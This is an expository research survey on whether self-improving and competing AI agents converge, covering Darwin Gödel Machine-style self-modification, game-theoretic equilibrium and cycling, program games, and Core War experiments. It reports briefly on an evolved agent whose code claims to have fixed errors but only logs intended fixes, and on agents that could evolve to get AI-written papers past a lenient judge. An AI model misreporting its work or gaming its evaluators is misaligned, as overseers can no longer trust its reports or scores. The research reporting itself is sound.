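Working systems replace the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Another language model studies one of the agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent makes to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if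 it can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks and compared several versions of the system. The table shows each version's score on a sample of the tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
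| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row is closest to Omohundro's picture, because a single agent repeatedly changes itself. It improved very little on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. One bad change could hold back everything that followed, and bad changes were common. Even in the full system, only 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code.

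The best agent on SWE-bench also had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. This is evidence that self-improvement can get stuck at a worse design, as Krueger suggested, although chance may explain some of the score differences.

Many of the changes were sensible and fairly general, such as viewing and editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. But how much a design helped depended on the language model. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7% with the model used in that run. With two other models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The best agent from the SWE-bench run transferred much better, raising a newer model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. These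 results suggest that agents with different language models may benefit from different designs.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues examined how well an agent's benchmark score predicts later improvement, measured by the best score among its descendants. In two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.44.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 20 tasks out of 50, and each of its three descendants solves 30. A second agent solves 25, but each of its three descendants solves 20. The second agent has the higher score on its own, but the first agent's family has solved 110 tasks out of 200 and the second's only 85. The system would therefore usually modify the first agent.

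When Wang, Piękos and colleagues gave more weight to agents with more test results, this family measure correlated at 0.78 with later improvement on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. They left out the branch that contained the best descendant to avoid circularity. Without the weighting, the measure had only a small advantage on SWE-bench, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the earlier systems. The new system's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, close to the 32 solved by the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, but the new system used less than half the computing time.

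Some of the changes did less than they appeared to. Wang, Piękos and colleagues print code from one agent that diagnoses errors and reports that it has tried to fix them, but the code only records what it would do, such as installing a missing module. It is therefore risky to compare designs by reading descriptions of their features.

Neither study shows whether separate runs reach similar designs. Zhang and colleagues ran their system three times on Polyglot and got an average score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, but they compared only the scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared scores and computing time, not designs. Zhang and colleagues report that agents could implement the same feature in very different ways, with very different effects on performance.

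Some other systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which aims to search the entire space of agent designs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This removes one restriction that might make agents look alike and gives them more ways to differ.

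Researchers could test for convergence by starting with very different agents and comparing the programs that result. They could then delete a useful feature from those programs, such as the ability to edit part of a file, and see whether later versions reinvent it. The runs would need to use different language models, since agents with the same model might make the same changes only because the model had learned them from human programmers.

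## Does competition bring changing agents to a stable point?

An agent without rivals can improve itself towards a fixed target, but an agent with rivals also has to cope with their changes. Competition might eliminate every design but one, adding to the pressure that Omohundro described. It might also preserve a variety of designs, because an agent sometimes wins by being different from everyone else.

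### Equilibrium and stability

In game theory, a *strategy* is a complete plan for playing a game, much like a policy, and a mixed strategy chooses between plans at random. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff, $\pi_i$ is that player's strategy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, then

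$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and plans has at least one such equilibrium. But players who move away from an equilibrium may have no reason to return to it.

Biologists therefore use a stricter idea, the *evolutionarily stable strategy*. Suppose almost everyone in a population plays $x$ and a few mutants play $y$. If $E(a,b)$ is the average payoff of $a$ against $b$, then $x$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $y$,

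$$E(x,x) > E(y,x), \quad\text{or}\quad E(x,x) = E(y,x) \ \text{ and } \ E(x,y) > E(y,y).$$

So mutants must either do worse against the majority than its own members do, or do equally well against the majority but worse than its members against other mutants. In the standard model of evolution, a population close to such a strategy returns to it, so it is a stable point in the sense Grace asks about.

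A game can have several stable points. If drivers only want to avoid collisions, everyone driving on the left is evolutionarily stable, and so is everyone driving on the right. Choosing a side by tossing a coin is also a Nash equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a small majority on either side gives everyone a reason to join it.

### A population that never settles

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. It isn't evolutionarily stable, because mutants that always play rock average 0 against both the majority and one another, the same as the majority does.

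The standard model of evolution, the *replicator dynamics*, makes each strategy's share of the population grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the average is 0 and

$$\dot r = r(s-p), \qquad \dot p = p(r-s), \qquad \dot s = s(p-r).$$

The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product $rps$ never changes. The product is about 0.037 when the shares are equal and 0.031 in a population with 50% rock and 25% each of the others, so that population can never reach equal shares. Paper spreads at the expense of rock, then scissors spreads, then rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Each strategy's share averages a third over a full cycle, so someone who looked only at long-run averages would think the population had settled.

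Small changes to the rules alter the result. If a win scores 2 and a loss still scores −1, the equal mix becomes evolutionarily stable and the population spirals in towards it. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, the population spirals outwards. It also spirals outwards in the original game if it updates in separate steps using a common learning rule called exponential weights. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares this rule with two others that also become the replicator dynamics as the steps shrink. The three rules can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with only two strategies.

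Reaching equilibrium wouldn't make the agents alike either. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium shares are a third for each move, and a population can match them with a third of its agents always playing rock, a third always playing paper and a third always playing scissors.

### A game that defeats a broad class of rules

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule for changing strategies, within a certain broad class, leads to equilibrium in every game. The proof uses a known game with three options per player. Each cell of its payoff table gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's, and the bold cells are equilibria.

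| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
| Centre | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| Bottom | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

Some mixed strategies are equilibria too, and they connect the six bold cells into a closed loop. For example, if the row player chooses Top, any mixture of Left and Right by the column player gives an equilibrium.

The rules in the theorem are continuous, depend only on the players' current strategies and never move players away from an equilibrium. A rule counts as converging only if each pair of strategies can also be given a number, like a height, that falls steadily as the players move until they reach an equilibrium, and that is the same all along the loop.

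The set of all pairs of mixed strategies is a solid shape with no holes. If every path ran downhill to the loop, we could follow the paths to shrink this shape into a thin tube around the loop. But the tube has a hole through the middle, like a ring, and this kind of shrinking can't create a hole. So no rule in the class can bring every starting point to the loop.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the result depends on both the unusual game and the strict definition of convergence. Almost all games have separate equilibria instead of a connected loop. In those games, players converge if they simply pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. The same rule works in the game above if convergence only requires players to end up at some equilibrium.

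However, a player has to find an equilibrium before moving towards it, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that converges in every game must have steps that are hard to compute, unless equilibria are easy to find. They prove this for two families of rules and leave the general case open. They add that in seventy years of trying, nobody has found a rule that always converges and has steps that are easy to compute.

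Settling for an approximate equilibrium doesn't always help. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the impossibility paper, describes a family of games in which rules of this kind can't converge even to strategies whose payoffs are within about 0.09 of the best reply's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result assumes that players also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Even jumping to random strategies will eventually reach an approximate equilibrium, but it could take an extremely long time.

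A population that doesn't reach equilibrium may still behave predictably. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes treating the cycles and cycle-like sets where a population ends up as the outcome of the game. *α-Rank* uses a related idea to evaluate competing agents by how much time an evolving population spends with each combination of strategies. In one of its examples, two players prefer different events but would rather attend either one together than go separately. The populations spend half their time at each of the two joint outcomes and almost none apart. An evaluator can report those proportions, but they don't identify a single stable point.

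### Skill and cycles together

Most contests aren't pure cycles. A strong chess player usually beats a weak one, whatever openings they choose. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that the games people enjoy all combine skill and cycles in the same way. They picture each game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of about the same skill beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle because there are a huge number of ways to be mediocre, and narrow at both ends because there are few ways to lose to everyone and few ways to be excellent.

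They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Two strategies can use their opening moves to signal identity numbers to each other, then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. In noughts and crosses, 47 strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses this way. In Go, players could signal about 1,000 bits by the order in which they fill half the board, which allows a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, but an agent that learns only to beat its latest opponent could keep switching between weak strategies for a very long time.

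To look for the shape in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents for each of several games, mostly by varying a search algorithm's random choices and how far it looked ahead. Some of the agents tried to lose. The researchers found an equilibrium among all the agents, put the agents it used into a top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both ends. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in records of human games from two chess sites. *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among players who won 40% to 60% of their games.

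The picture also explains why training against a single opponent can fail. An agent trained to beat rock learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. An agent that has to beat rock, paper and scissors at once can succeed only by moving to a higher level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the whole population on average. Small populations cycled through the same strategies, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments.

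This is the best theoretical support for the idea that competition makes agents more alike, since there may be very few ways to excel. But the strongest agents in these experiments were mostly thorough versions of two search algorithms, so their lack of variety may partly reflect how the researchers made them. Even on a 3×3 Go board, the top level contained more than one strategy.

The choice of games matters more. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, they need to mix more and more strategies as they improve, so the shape widens towards the top. In the Disc game, an artificial game, no population size prevented cycling. People invented chess and Go to be enjoyable, and they would soon stop playing a game in which practice never helped. Nobody selected markets or wars this way, so they could resemble Blotto more than chess.

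### Agents that predict one another

Agents that reason about their rivals might reach an equilibrium without this trial and error. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat the same game forever eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, maximises expected reward and gives some probability to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer called this probability a *grain of truth*.

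The condition is hard to meet because an ideal Bayesian agent usually has to be more complex than anything it considers possible, and two agents can't each be more complex than the other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where the condition holds. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some step, or until the first defection, and then defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same type, so each player's beliefs include what the other will do. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best replies are no longer among the strategies they consider.

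Leike and colleagues solved the problem for a very large set of policies, which includes every computable policy and the ideal Bayesian agents. They used a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). It reports whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about which of its own outputs is more likely and then produce the other one, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, so that both outputs are equally likely and neither answer is wrong.

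Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian agents may fail to converge if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and could win every time by always playing heads. The second could win every time by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But both players have priors like those Leike and Hutter used against AIXI, which lead them to expect zero reward forever if they deviate, so neither discovers the better strategy.

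*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, giving each the probability it assigns to that hypothesis being true, and acts for a while as if its pick were true. This makes it explore enough to correct its mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable environment, even one they don't know beforehand.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends this work. It proves that ordinary Bayesian agents also converge if they know the game and repeat it forever. The 2016 paper had stated that the agents must also know that the others are Bayesian, but this isn't necessary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has agents predict their own actions as well as other agents'. An agent can then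 learn something about similar agents from its own choices, which makes new forms of cooperation possible.

These theorems prove convergence only for agents that all have access to the same reflective oracle. No computer can run such an oracle exactly. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but can't calculate how close it has come. The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the prisoner's dilemma example, they may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their initial beliefs.

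### Agents that read one another's code

Software agents may be able to inspect one another's code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect.

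The same trick can enforce many other outcomes. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Let two identical programs each cooperate with probability $q$ when they recognise each other, and defect against everything else. Each earns an average of

$$3q^2 + 5q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = 1 + 3q - q^2.$$

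This is 3 if $q = 1$, 2.25 if $q = 0.5$ and 1 if $q = 0$. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1, so every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. More generally, Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that, roughly, programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves against opponents trying to minimize their payoff.

Reading each other's code can therefore put agents in a group under strong pressure to be identical, but the group could settle on almost any program. Cooperation that depends on identical code is also fragile. If another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will defect against each other, even though each cooperates with its own copies.

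Other programs can cooperate even when their code differs. One kind, the Löbian FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Another kind cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. With two players, the chain of simulations soon ends, but with three, each simulation starts $2 - 2\epsilon$ new ones on average. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, that average is 1.9, and the tenth generation would contain more than 600 simulations. Even with two players, this method can't sustain all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

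### Programs that fight over memory

The experiment closest to the situation in Grace's question uses Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and each tries to be the last one running. The memory holds both instructions and data, so a program can overwrite itself or its rivals. Warriors often copy themselves to many places, scan for enemies or "bomb" the memory with instructions that stop any program that runs them.

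In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. In each round, the system keeps the more successful modifications until it has a warrior that does well against its predecessors. That warrior then joins the opponents for the next round. The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

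The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the resulting programs beat or tied with 283 of the 294 (96.3%). But each one beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so most specialized in beating one opponent. Programs taken straight from the language model, without any selection, beat an average of 1.7%.

They then ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human warriors and tested the winners against 317 other human warriors that they had not used in selection.

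| Measure | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|
| Share of the 317 human warriors beaten or tied | Rose |
| Differences between runs in results against these warriors | Fell |
| Change in results from one round to the next | Fell |
| Differences between runs in code | Stayed about the same |

So the programs became more general, and separate runs became more alike in behaviour but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this with convergent evolution, in which different species develop similar traits through different genes. They suggest there may be a universal attractor in behaviour. They also stress that the pressure towards convergence is weak. It didn't appear in every run, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

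### Why did the runs become more alike?

Kumar and colleagues partly expected the slowdown within each run. After one round, a new opponent makes up half of the opposition, but after nine it makes up only a tenth, so each new opponent changes the target less. This doesn't explain why runs with different starting programs became more similar to one another.

Keeping old opponents reduced cycling, as the spinning-top picture predicts. The number of rock-paper-scissors triples fell by 77% when each warrior faced up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest one. But the warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest opponent. In every version, the search also started from all the earlier winners, so a run could keep their good tactics even after it stopped using them as opponents.

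The shared language model is a more serious concern. Every run used the same model, instructions and example programs, so repeated editing could have gradually replaced 96 different human styles with the model's own habits. If so, we might expect the code to converge too, and it didn't. However, the researchers compared code by using another model to turn its text into a list of numbers, so different names and comments could have hidden similar designs. Those numbers do reflect some of what the code does, since they could be used to predict 44% of the variation in how general a warrior was. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated language models would be a much better test.

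The search used two coarse measures of behaviour: how many parallel processes a warrior started and how much memory it touched. The system kept the best warrior for each combination of the two, which preserved variety during a round. The finding of convergence comes from results against 317 opponents, not from these measures, but the measures may have influenced which tactics the search could find.

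Comparing results also has a weakness, because warriors that beat nearly everyone must have similar results. If two unrelated warriors each beat a random 50% of opponents, their results will differ against half of the opponents. If each beats 80%, their results will differ against only 32%, and if each beats 95%, against fewer than 10%. Some of the convergence could therefore be a side effect of success. Below 50%, winning more makes results differ more, so this effect can't explain convergence among weak warriors. Researchers could check by comparing the evolved warriors with human ones that win equally often.

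Kumar and colleagues started from varied designs and saw the differences shrink, which is most of what a test for a stable point requires. But they didn't disturb the later warriors to see whether their behaviour would return to what it had been. The warriors also didn't design their own successors, and earlier winners stayed fixed while new ones adapted to them.

### Parasites and judges

Letting programs reproduce freely can lead to a different result. Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, filled a shared memory with programs that copied themselves and competed for processor time. Kumar and colleagues cite it as an early example of complex ecological behaviour, including parasites. A parasite in Tierra had no instructions for copying itself, so it ran a neighbour's. This made it shorter and quicker to copy, but it couldn't take over, because a memory full of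 parasites would contain no instructions for copying them. Competition therefore favoured at least two designs, one of which depended on the other.

A warrior in Digital Red Queen has to do well against a list of opponents, which favours all-round ability. In Tierra, a program only had to leave copies of itself, and exploiting a common neighbour was a good way to do so. Real competition between agents would probably involve both kinds of pressure. A company might build the best general agent, or a cheap one that relies on other companies' agents.

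In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but also let the judges that score the agents evolve. Each judge stays fixed for a period. A challenger replaces it only by doing better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the scores the old judge gave.

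Replacing a judge permanently changed the ranking of the agents, although the best lineage survived. When the system kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed. The system's best agent passed 82.1% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a similar search with fixed scoring. In that run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the programming agent and the judge both used. This suggests many improvements helped with more than one job, but both jobs involved understanding code, and the agents chose how much code to share.

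In another experiment, the system wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Some searches judged these functions only by how well the robot learned to walk, while others gradually put larger obstacles in its way. Iacob and colleagues then tested the functions on jumping. With obstacles, the average score was 0.365 rather than 0.306, and the standard deviation was 0.053 rather than 0.128. As in Core War, a changing challenge produced better and more uniform results on a new test. However, the researchers ran only five searches of each kind, and they didn't compare the designs of the functions.

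Fixed examples also limit how far agents and judges can drift together. One judge accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, and agents that evolved to get papers past it might have learned little about good research. The researchers corrected this by also rewarding new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier judge had accepted. The selected judge accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. Any stable point in such a system would therefore depend partly on the examples and corrections people chose.
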